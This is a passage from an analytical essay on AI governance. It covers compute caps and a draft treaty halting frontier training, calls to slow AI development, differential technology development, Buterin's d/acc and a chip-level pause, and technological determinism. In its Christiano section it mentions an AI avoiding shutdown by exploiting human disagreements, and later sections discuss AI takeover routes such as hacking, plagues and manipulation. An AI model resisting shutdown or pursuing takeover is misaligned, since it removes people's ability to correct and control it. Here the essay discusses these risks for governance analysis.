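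The calculation leaves out a good deal, most importantly that clusters could work together. Ten clusters working together would cut the gap from a factor of 500 to a factor of 50. If compute needs fall by a factor of 3 a year, the time to close it would drop from 5.7 years to 3.6. Five hundred clusters, or 8,000 chips, could do the whole run in a year without any algorithmic progress, and the median estimate of smuggled chips is about 80 times that number.

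It is less clear how close anyone is to doing this. Barnett points out that leading companies keep publishing research on distributed training, and that a smaller group has trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, using participants who did not have to trust one another. This shows that the method works at a moderate scale, but not that thousands of tiny clusters could train a frontier model without spending most of their time exchanging data, or without anyone noticing the traffic.

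Other omissions make the calculation too pessimistic. Sixteen chips may not have enough memory to train a large model, however long they run. Governments could also lower the cap. Cutting it from 16 chips to one would gain them 2.5 years if compute needs fall by a factor of 3 a year, but only about eight months at a factor of 60. They would also have to track many more owners. Research limits would gain more time. If they reduced the yearly factor to 1.5, the cap would last more than fifteen years. Barnett's plan therefore needs these limits, though scientists would resent them more than any other part of it.

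The starting figure of 10²⁶ is also a guess. If a dangerous model needed ten times as much compute, the cap would last about two years longer at a factor of 3, but only about seven months longer at a factor of 60.

Nobody has to train a dangerous model on a small cluster if they can download one. Some companies publish the weights of their models, so the lag between the best private models and the best published ones sets another deadline. Barnett's examples of the top open models both come from Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The treaty proposal he wrote with Scher puts the leading Chinese company about six months behind the American frontier. If the companies closest behind keep publishing, a dangerous capability could be available to everyone roughly six months after it first appears, which is sooner than any date in the table. However, companies choose whether to publish,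 and a government can forbid publication much more effectively than it can stop people from finding better algorithms.

### A treaty to stop at the current level

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, turns this plan into a draft treaty. Barnett is one of its four authors, all from MIRI, so it is not independent support for his paper, but it gives numbers where his paper is general.

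The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low enough that companies could not repeat some training runs they had completed by 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because by the time a treaty takes effect, better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same compute.

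Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. On the figures above, a 16-chip cluster would need five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so this cap on unmonitored clusters would be the main means of enforcing that limit. But the same cluster could pass 10²² in under three weeks, so enforcing the approval requirement for medium-sized runs on unmonitored clusters would depend on informants and intelligence work.

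At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Better monitoring equipment might later let them visit less often. They would also check that the medium-sized runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing banned research. States would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to verify compliance with the research limits. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

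The United States and China would at first run the agreement through an executive council, which other powerful states might join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want nearly every state to join, and they would use export controls against those that did not. States that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other members might eventually disrupt their AI projects.

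The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in *alignment*, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and once experts agreed the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. They accept that no government wants such a treaty yet and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence. They also think the treaty's terms would be enough only if states adopted them soon, because AI that needs less compute would undermine the treaty.

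### Objections to compute thresholds

Compute measures what goes into a model, but a regulator cares about what the model can do. A small model trained carefully on biological data might be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. Scher and colleagues would answer that compute is at least visible before training finishes, whereas capability tests come afterwards, when the weights already exist. This is a good reason to treat high compute as a warning sign, but a less convincing reason to ban every general model above a fixed limit. The treaty's limit is low enough that it would catch many harmless models.

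The link between training compute and capability may also be weakening as developers gain more capability from inference scaling. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference might also require large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring. That may well be true when a model first reaches a dangerous level, but algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed to run models, so monitoring large clusters would probably be enough only for a limited time.

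Sudden advances are harder to handle. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, slow enough for governments to notice that a limit on compute is losing its effect and lower it. But they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years of progress at that rate. An advance of the same size during the treaty might come with little warning. They propose restricting research to prevent this, so a treaty about chips would also have to limit what scientists may study and publish.

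Many people will object to that on principle and fear that governments would misuse the power to monitor data centres and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research, and that safeguards could keep the new powers narrow. They also argue that having no treaty would be worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. This comparison is convincing only to someone who already believes that superintelligence is likely and that its owners could control it. If superintelligence is many years away, the surveillance would begin years before any benefit, which is uncertain.

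A different complaint is that the treaty is too lenient because it leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a state that withdrew could start a large training run almost at once. Destroying the chips and the factories might give everyone else a decade's warning. Scher and colleagues kept them so that people could still use existing AI, and they hope that governments that had agreed to a treaty would also be willing to enforce it. In Gan's model of a pause, the warning time shrinks as computing power grows, which suggests that this hope would become harder to justify each year.

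### Slowing now to be able to brake later

Barnett wants governments to keep the option of slowing AI down, and Paul Christiano thinks companies should already be using it. Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led safety work at the American government's AI institute, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. He gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that developers should probably slow down immediately, and not speed up again until they can slow down when it matters. He means that they should stop training larger and smarter models for now, not that anyone should abandon AI.

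Christiano argues that AI already does much of the work of building AI, and that if it took over most of the rest, it might go from having moderate effects to being superhuman within a few months. He expects that developers would want to slow down at some point in those months, but doubts that they could, because whatever they would need to slow down safely would take longer than that to build. In terms of the earlier model, *R*, the date when people accept the danger, would come so shortly before *E* that there would be no time for *L*. He proposes doing the work of *L* first and postponing *E* in the meantime.

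Christiano thinks the biggest gap is in security. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says that if a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, someone might well steal the weights or the methods. A rival who had them would press on, and the company could not keep waiting. He therefore wants the leading companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect both. He also thinks that neither companies nor governments are good enough at noticing when a model is becoming dangerous. Even if they noticed, shutting it down might be difficult. A model trying to avoid shutdown could exploit disagreements between people, and the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was misbehaving or the government was abusing its power.

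Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thinks the risk that AI takes control from humanity in that year is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and that the overall risk is roughly 50 percent if companies build as fast as they can. As he says himself, these figures are not based on a model or a set of past cases, so they are only his opinion. His best evidence for a short deadline is a finding by Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that is consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled in the previous six to twelve months. Faster progress makes a sudden jump more plausible, but it does not show whether AI will take over the research that still needs people.

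But the argument does not depend on his figures being right. Suppose the chance of a very fast transition is only 5 percent, and good security would take two years to build. A company that waited for clear signs of danger would still start too late if the transition turned out to be very fast. The lower figure does reduce how much a company should be willing to give up. It would justify spending heavily on security at once, but perhaps not halting research.

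It is also unclear how much a pause would improve security. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a commentary largely sympathetic to Christiano, treats theft as a serious problem but doubts that anyone could protect a model from a foreign state once it runs on commercial cloud services around the world. A company might have some chance of protecting a model it kept to itself. If so, Christiano's case is stronger for models that haven't been released, and strongest for models that haven't been trained, which brings him close to Barnett's position.

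Security and verification can also conflict. A company that wants to keep its methods from a foreign government will not readily admit inspectors from that government. Good security would let American companies slow down without having their lead stolen, but China would have no way of knowing they had slowed down, and so no reason to do the same.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, therefore proposes that companies pause their AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious, while the American government tries to negotiate a deal such as the Scher treaty. If China refused, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland is responding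 to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and thinks that the risk can be made very small "with the right choices". Lifland reads him as relying mainly on a slowdown within the United States. Scher estimates that this would last about six months, so it could work only if the remaining safety problems are nearly solved.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, makes a more hopeful point about *L*. He told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people, among them the heads of the AI companies and the leaders of a couple of countries, could slow AI down if they agreed to. They might agree quickly, but finding and monitoring millions of chips would take longer, and without that monitoring, each would have to trust the others to slow down.

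### Does an invisible deadline justify acting early?

Barnett advises governments to act early because they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. Taken alone, this reasoning would also have justified registering every computer in 1996, which would have been absurd, because nobody could see the point of no return for AI then either. Our inability to see the deadline does not tell us whether it is near.

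Let *h* be the chance that governments lose the option during the next year without noticing, *p* the chance that they will later need it, and *D* the damage if they need it and no longer have it. The expected damage from waiting a year is *h* × *p* × *D*. A measure that would preserve the option for that year is worth taking if its downsides are smaller than this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h* is 5 percent, *p* is 10 percent and *D* is 1,000. The expected loss from waiting is 5. If tracking chips costs 1 and halting large training runs costs 50, governments should track the chips and let the training continue. But someone nearer to Christiano's view might put *h* at a third and *p* at a half. The expected loss is then about 167, which justifies the halt too. This calculation somewhat undervalues a halt, because a halt also prevents some harm directly. In 1996 *h* was close to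 zero, so even cheap measures would have failed the test.

So the case for acting early rests on evidence that *h* is rising, such as the growth in chip sales and the falling cost of training. That evidence supports most of what Barnett recommends. He wants governments to find out where the chips are, require new ones to report their location, keep chip-making concentrated, develop monitoring equipment and make companies disclose what their models can do. He also wants the United States and China to begin exchanging information. These measures would prepare governments to regulate AI without stopping anyone from training a model. A halt would require far greater sacrifices, and to justify one, Scher and colleagues need their further claim that superintelligence carries a substantial risk of extinction.

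The rule breaks down if *D* is unlimited, as it may seem to be when the possible damage is human extinction. Any chance of such damage then justifies any precaution, including precautions that contradict one another. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause might itself be irreversible, because investment drives much of AI's progress, investors frighten easily, and the money would be hard to bring back once it had gone. Wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence as a result would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

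Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this hard to believe. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people are not going to forget about it, and she thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. Her argument is the stronger one on the danger of never restarting. AI research has lost its funding before and recovered, and wolajacy concedes that computers would keep improving without the investment boom, which suggests that AI would be delayed rather than permanently lost. But during a delay of decades, people would also die whom better medicine might have saved, and Grace's comparison does not include an estimate of those deaths.

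Some early measures could even bring the deadline closer. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand so they can hide some when it begins. Governments might encourage this if they announced limits on training five years in advance. They could reduce the danger by tracking chips before threatening to restrict them, which would leave states less time to build a secret stockpile.

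## The case for rational, decentralised and coordinated technology

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, most of the world's AI chips would sit in monitored data centres, and governments would decide what anyone could train on them. Some writers start instead by asking what kind of technology people should build at all. Their answers can be summarised as three demands. Technology should be *rational*, chosen because it serves human ends and not merely because it is profitable or a rival has it. It should be *decentralised*, so that many people own it, run it and benefit from it. And it should be *coordinated*, with shared rules that keep its parts compatible and safe.

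Russell had some sympathy with all of this. *Was Bertrand Russell a Futurist?* (Notaro, 2012) quotes him on each point but doesn't combine the points into a programme. Russell calls people rational to the extent that intelligence "informs and controls" their desires, and he expects improvement to come from intelligence spreading widely. In *The Impact of Science on Society* he gives four conditions for a stable scientific society: a single government with a monopoly of armed force, prosperity in every part of the world, birth rates low enough that the population more or less stops growing, and room for individual initiative along with "the greatest diffusion of power compatible with maintaining the necessary political and economic framework".

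Notaro leans towards coordination. He notes that nobody has yet made a great biological discovery in a garage, and he thinks only governments and other powerful groups can regulate the most dangerous technologies. Yet he complains that the United States keeps some military research secret for 20 or 30 years, so the citizens who pay for it cannot judge it. He is least convincing on AI, where he expects any machine that learns for itself to become moral as well as clever. By Russell's definition in *Icarus*, rationality helps people get what they want, whatever that is, so it would make a machine with cruel aims better at pursuing them. The demand for rational technology therefore has to cover the ends people choose as well as the means.

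The main difficulty lies in Russell's last condition, that power be spread only as far as the political framework can support. Writers in an older tradition thought power could be spread much further than Russell believed.

### Tools small enough to control

Nineteenth-century anarchists such as Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Peter Kropotkin held that concentrated power always reproduces itself, even when workers seize it. *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains people to build AI, traces this idea through three twentieth-century writers on technology. The essay is hostile to all three, but their arguments are better than it suggests.

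Lewis Mumford, an American sociologist, distinguished *democratic technics*, which individuals can understand, maintain and operate, from *authoritarian technics*, large systems that force people to adapt to them. In the late 1960s he wrote of a "megamachine" whose parts were human beings. His earliest example was the labour force that built the pyramids, and he thought modern bureaucracies and corporations were megamachines too. He eventually decided that nobody could dismantle such systems from inside, and that only a "great refusal" by the whole of society would work.

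Mumford admired the age of wood, water and wind, but his distinction between democratic and authoritarian technics does not depend on nostalgia. People who understand a tool can see when it does harm, and if they can also repair it, they can change it without asking permission. Democratic technics are therefore usually corrigible in Collingridge's sense.

Ivan Illich, an Austrian Catholic priest writing in the 1970s, explained how people lose this freedom. Some tools, as they spread, rearrange the world until nobody can manage without them. Cars produce sprawl, and in a sprawling city people cannot walk to work. Illich called this a *radical monopoly*. A court can break up a car company but cannot easily make the suburbs walkable again. He therefore wanted limits set in advance, and in *Energy and Equity* he proposed a 15 mph speed limit for vehicles so that cars would not displace bicycles.

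Illich's proposal directly answers the Collingridge dilemma, because he would limit something measurable, such as speed, before anybody knew all the harms of fast traffic. The compute limit in the Scher treaty has the same form and the same drawback, because a crude limit stops good uses along with bad ones. At 15 miles per hour, for example, a ten-mile ambulance ride takes 40 minutes, compared with 12 minutes at 50.

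The American social theorist Murray Bookchin proposed a political system in which citizens' assemblies in each municipality would debate and vote directly on matters such as land use and the allocation of resources. The municipalities would federate to coordinate across regions but keep ultimate sovereignty. The system is attractive because the people who make a decision also have to live with it. For dangerous technology, though, local sovereignty is a serious weakness. If the federation cannot overrule its members, one town can keep a laboratory for engineering viruses even if its neighbours vote against it, and they will share the consequences.

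### Building the protection first

Mumford and Illich asked people to refuse certain technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested changing the order in which technologies arrive, an idea called *differential technology development*. He proposed speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it, instead of promoting or resisting progress as a whole. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

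The principle has a precedent in China's Warring States period, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught the neighbours how to defend their cities. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes this as perhaps the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to blunt others. A paper of the same title, which Sandberg wrote with Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, gives the modern example of low-emission energy, which governments have promoted ahead of other technologies because of the harm fossil fuels do. The paper suggests that research funders, regulators and companies could apply the same reasoning to synthetic biology and AI.

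Sandberg prefers this approach because he doubts that bans can last. He discusses Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture*, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. Reviewing past bans, he finds that they can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning with little trouble because hardly anyone wanted it. Bans tend to fail when people have strong reasons to want a technology and can develop it cheaply in small, hidden places. The American government could not contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code is easy to copy and send abroad. Sandberg expects someone to eventually develop deadly technologies that are this cheap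 and easy to hide, even if they are illegal.

If so, the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and records of smallpox inoculation in China go back to 1549. He argues that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that struck the New World.

Suppose a tool for designing dangerous viruses arrives in year 10 and adequate defences arrive in year 15, and that each year in between carries a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. Over the five years, the chance is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 percent. If extra funding brings the defences forward by three years, the gap shrinks to two years and the chance falls to about 8 percent. Delaying the tool by three years would reduce the risk equally in this calculation, but it would require the cooperation of everyone who might build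 the tool, whereas a single government or charity can pay for the defences.

This makes the principle useful even when rivals cannot agree. It reduces the damage if the window for control closes, though it does not keep that window open. Its weakness is that research does not divide neatly into the protective and the dangerous. Knowing how a virus might escape a vaccine can help someone improve either the vaccine or the virus. The principle also leaves open who decides which research counts as protective, and a ministry with that power might be what Mumford feared.

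### Defence without a commander

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, tries to avoid that outcome with a programme he calls *d/acc*, in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that technology has on balance done enormous good, but that maximising profit will not automatically produce the technologies people most need. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because people worried about the climate and paid for decades of work. Buterin therefore wants rational and coordinated technology too, though he dislikes plans that give a small group extreme power and hope it behaves well.

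His main reason for combining defence with decentralisation is political. When attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may end up ruling them, but when defence is easy, they can govern themselves. He partly credits Switzerland's mountains for its success in spreading power among its cantons, and contrasts the country with the open steppes of Eurasia. The example is suggestive, but North Korea is also mountainous, so while easy defence may allow free government, it is clearly not enough to produce it.

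The programme is most persuasive in its details. Many of the technologies Buterin recommends would make some form of compulsion or dependence less necessary.

| Danger | Defences Buterin favours | What people would need less |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne disease | Air filters, air testing, germ-killing far-UVC lamps, vaccines that anyone may copy and make locally | Lockdowns and mandates |
| Hacking | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems | Intrusive hunts for individual hackers |
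| Fraudulent or duplicate accounts | Zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact such as their citizenship without revealing who they are | Handing over identity documents |
| Falsehoods online | Community Notes, which favours corrections that users across the political spectrum approve | Censorship |
| Broken supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for living semi-independently | Long international supply lines |

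Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, defends the combination by describing what happens if people give up any part of it. If they spread technology widely but neglect defence, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes over permanently. If they pursue defence through central control, the centre may be the source of the danger. If they try to stop progress, whoever cheats most will get ahead. He allows that slowing down sometimes works for a while, and counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

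None of this explains why people would keep choosing defensive technology when something else paid better. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* points out that the programme relies on people building only approved kinds of technology and giving social approval to others who do the same. That culture would have to outlive everyone who now supports it, and incentives often shape culture. Buterin's partial answer is to fund projects that benefit everyone but make little profit because open designs are hard to sell. He has helped develop several methods of public funding, and admits that one of them tends to become a popularity contest.

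### Air filters and a dangerous design

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and pocket testers detect the new virus. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak disappears within two months without anyone being forced to do anything.

Filters and precautions together could plausibly end an outbreak that neither would end alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect three others. Filters halve that to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. If 60 percent of infected people also take precautions that prevent 80 percent of the infections they would have caused, the figure becomes 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78, and the outbreak dies out. The same precautions without filters would leave it at 1.56. No central authority has to run this defence, and a few broken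 filters hardly matter because each contributes only a little.

Now suppose someone publishes the design of a virus that would normally spread from each person to six others. With the same defences the figure is again 1.56, so the outbreak still grows, but more slowly. If each round of infection takes five days, 100 cases lead to about 1,400 new cases in the sixth round, a month later. Without defences they would lead to more than 4 million. Buterin hoped in 2023 that people might one day have a vaccine within a month of a pandemic starting. A vaccine that arrived by then, after about 3,800 cases in all, could still stop this outbreak. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a forum post that its author marks as an unpolished draft, recommends concentrating on filters, far-UVC and better protective equipment, which can be used before anyone has identified the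 virus.

Spreading the design, unlike spreading the filters, raises the risk. Suppose each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing the virus, through malice or accident. If five laboratories hold the design, the chance of a release in a given year is about 0.05 percent. If 10,000 people hold it, the chance is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Nielsen describes science and technology as "a force democratizing Armageddon". No one can reverse the publication, just as a developer cannot recall the weights of an AI model after strangers have downloaded them.

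Governments should not automatically be trusted with every dangerous design. Buterin points out that research funded by several major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic. The pandemic's origin is still disputed, but his argument requires only that this is possible. If carelessness gave each of the five laboratories a 1 in 100 chance of a release each year, their combined risk would be about 4.9 percent a year, about the same as that of 500 outsiders at 1 in 10,000 each. Restricting a design to a few holders helps only if they are careful, and secrecy makes it difficult for anyone else to check whether they are.

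Decentralisation therefore works well for defences where each contribution adds protection, and badly for dangers where one failure is enough to cause harm. That distinction resolves some of the conflict between the demands, but people who want to decentralise air filters also need someone to keep the dangerous design from spreading.

### Who makes the rules?

Russell thought scientific technique worked against anarchism because it requires many people to cooperate under a single direction. Buterin likes solar panels because they let a household make its own electricity, but no household can make the panels. According to Cosmos Institute, Marx similarly argued against Proudhon that changing who owns production does not decentralise it if the process itself requires centralisation.

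The essay applies this to today's campaigners who want communities to own their AI systems and build small models for particular tasks. Someone would have to pay for the chips, set standards so that the systems worked together, settle disputes over data, and protect the communities from far richer companies. The essay concludes that voluntary agreements could not do all this, because communities lack the money, skills and legal authority. Campaigners also have to say which community they mean, and how they would stop an articulate minority from taking over meetings. And small models might mean giving up large public benefits, such as those from AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

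The essay offers an alternative in the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. Many of the arrangements failed, but some lasted for centuries. In the successful ones, the people who used the resource made the rules and noticed violations during their ordinary work, and overlapping checks kept any single failure from ending the arrangement. Larger disputes went to a higher level. In eastern Spain, local associations share out the water within each canal, and a tribunal settles disputes between communities. The tribunal has met outside Valencia Cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries.

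For AI, this would mean giving much of the responsibility to bodies that already exist. Oncologists would judge AI used in cancer treatment, because they learn its faults by using it. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify a practice that relied on unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge the practice higher premiums. AI companies would then have to satisfy many authorities instead of capturing one regulator.

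This is a good description of how rules and decentralisation can support each other, but a reader commenting beneath the essay identifies a weakness. Fishermen want to catch fish now and still have fish next year, so their interests are balanced, but taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars mainly want to keep their jobs, and may call the cars unsafe for that reason. The commenter also defends Proudhon, arguing that self-government on a small scale "fails very gracefully", and would rather see people try it in apartment buildings and shops than have it imposed through a grand scheme. That is a sensible way to find out what works, provided the failures stay small.

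A more important limitation is that all these bodies govern how people use AI, not how companies make it. The essay concedes that no number of them can undo the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies, and that securing model weights and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities need some coordination by or between states. On climate change, Ostrom favoured letting cities, regions and countries cut emissions in parallel without waiting for a world treaty, and every tonne they cut helps. Her argument does not remove the need for coordination on dangerous technologies, because if nine countries secure a dangerous virus and the tenth publishes it, the nine achieve very little.

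The decentralisers' best reply is that central authorities also make mistakes, and that these mistakes affect everyone. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He also cites a scenario in which everyone wears a tag that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret, so that nobody can build a weapon unobserved. Such a system might prevent a catastrophe, but it would end the freedom that decentralisation is supposed to protect.

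Yet Buterin admits that decentralised groups are bad at dealing with harm. He advised Gitcoin Grants, which divided money among projects by a formula based on public support. People had no way to object to projects they thought harmful, and he realised that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. When he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, many hated the idea. He notes that even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

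### A brake that nobody owns

AI safety researchers raised this problem with Buterin, telling him that his defences would take too long. They argued that if superintelligence might arrive within about five years, governments had to slow down bad technology, because speeding up good technology was not enough. He found this the most compelling objection to his first essay, and in 2025 he proposed two measures in response.

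The milder one is legal liability. Users would pay for the damage they caused with AI, and so would its suppliers and developers, since many users could not afford to. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI hijacks their poorly secured equipment and uses it to do great harm, which would give everyone a reason to invest in defence. He prefers liability to rules based on the cost of training a model, because cheaper methods quickly make such rules obsolete. He accepts that liability would do little about armies, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

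If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that stopped it working unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed a new permission every week. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so the bodies could not stop one country's chips and leave another's running. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt.

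This is an ingenious compromise. It gives the centre a great deal of power, but only to stop everyone at once, which is of little use to a ruler who wants to favour his own side. Buterin contrasts it with a proposal that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits, which resembles the forced disarmament that Russell considered in 1945. Buterin's scheme would still let any one of the three bodies halt industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign. It would also work only if chip-makers installed the component and inspectors checked that they had. That is far easier while a few factories make the best chips, so the scheme depends on the kind of concentration Buterin generally opposes.

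Its effect would also fade. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, better methods would make up for a 90 percent cut in about two years and a 99 percent cut in about four. A pause would probably slow research too, so the effect might last somewhat longer. Buterin calls both of his measures stopgaps and expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

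The stopgaps are meant to allow time for Buterin's defences, but critics doubt that these would be enough against a superintelligence. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* argues that the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs always have good aims, and that it may not matter much if weaker ones do not. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario Buterin was responding to, challenges him to describe how the misaligned AIs would fail to take over in his version of events. Buterin's general answer is that an AI would have to hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and that there are defences against each. This is reasonable for an AI somewhat more capable than its opponents, but against a far more capable one it depends on people having thought of every method of attack.

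Exempting consumer devices from a pause could also shorten the time between people first seeing a dangerous AI and such an AI being able to run on an ordinary laptop. Suppose that, without a pause, a supercomputer could first run a dangerous AI in 2030 and a laptop could do so in 2035. A two-year pause might delay the supercomputer to 2032, but laptops would keep improving. If researchers also kept finding better methods, the laptop might still be ready in 2035, which would cut the gap from five years to three.

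## The case that the window has closed or never existed

Scher and colleagues want a treaty to allow time for safety research, and Buterin wants a pause to allow time for defences. Both plans assume that people can hold back a technology that would make them richer or stronger. Some writers think people never could, or no longer can.

Writers who think no window remains make three different claims. The first, *technological determinism*, is that control was never possible, because technology follows its own logic or competition leaves nobody a real choice. The second is that control was once possible but no longer is. The third and most cautious is that control would require an unlikely change in world politics, such as a world government.

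In terms of the earlier model, someone waiting for politics to change believes that *L* is long only because states cannot trust one another. One clear case of rivals controlling a powerful technology would refute the claim that they never can, but it would not show whether they can still control AI.

### A system that nobody steers

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the best-known argument that technology follows its own logic. He wrote about *la technique*, his term for efficient methods of every kind, in offices and schools as much as in factories. He did not expect any particular invention to ruin us. Cauthen points out in *The Ethics of Enjoyment* that Ellul even thought more technology could cure pollution and overpopulation.

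Ellul worried about how technical solutions accumulate. Each one creates new problems, which people solve with further techniques. As the techniques spread, they affect one another, and somebody has to make them fit together. Experts run the combined system, and nobody else understands it well enough to question them. Eventually the system moves in a direction that nobody chose. The theologian Cauthen compares this to a fire he lit in an old fireplace as a boy. When it burned too high, he kept piling on wood to smother the flames, which worked for a moment each time and then made the fire bigger.

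But the boy noticed what was happening and let the fire die down. Cauthen thinks that pessimists like Ellul treat a possible outcome as a probable one. He discusses a newspaper report on the then-new World Trade Center in New York, where computers controlled the lights and the offices had no switches. Anyone who wanted to work late on Tuesday had to tell the building's owners by noon on Monday. People there were adapting to a machine, but only because the designers had left out switches that an electrician could have added. Ellul's argument is a good reason to expect that linked systems will be expensive to change, as Collingridge also thought, but it does not show that nobody can change them.

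### Where Winner stops short of fatalism

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Winner (1977) takes Ellul seriously but asks who does the work behind what Ellul called *self-augmentation*, the constant growth of technique. Winner sees nothing mysterious in this growth, since thousands of scientists and engineers go to work each day in a society that admires what they do.

None of the people developing a technology has to want the overall result, and none can prevent it by resigning. The physicist Werner Heisenberg thought that a scientist who refused to make a discovery would change nothing, because someone else would make it. He noted that Otto Hahn, who discovered nuclear fission, always argued for using uranium only peacefully but had no influence on what the Americans did. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1947 that if scientists like him suppressed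 their work, they would leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

Heisenberg and Wiener may well have been right about individuals, but what scientists could do together is a separate question. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, gave a different reason for going ahead. He told a hearing in 1954 that he had doubted the case for a hydrogen bomb in 1949, when the design was poor, but that the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He was admitting that the design tempted him, which does not show that the decision was beyond anyone's control. People less attracted to the physics might have decided differently.

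Molecular biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend some research on DNA because it might be dangerous. Winner calls this the first such moratorium in memory but is unimpressed, because it soon ended when the scientists decided that existing safeguards were good enough. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts the same moratorium as a success because the biologists later adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. They disagree because Winner was looking for a field that had stopped rather than one that had become more careful.

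Winner still denies that any of this makes outcomes "inevitable in any absolute sense". He breaks strong determinism into two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting every pattern of social life, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. He thinks nobody can prove either without separating the effects of technology from those of geography, religion, markets and much else, which he considers impossible.

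Winner also gives an example of technology that did not spread. In antiquity, Hero of Alexandria built a simple steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, but the engine remained a toy and people used the cart only to wheel gods onto the stage in plays. The habit of quickly putting every invention to work therefore belongs to modern societies, not to technology as such. But he is equally impatient with people who say only that society is free to choose, since railways and electricity plainly changed modern life in ways that few people had decided on.

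### Competition and the open door

A common objection to determinism, which Winner quotes, is that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to go through it. Allan Dafoe, the governance director at Google DeepMind, answered this on the 80,000 Hours podcast by saying that military and economic competition forces us through.

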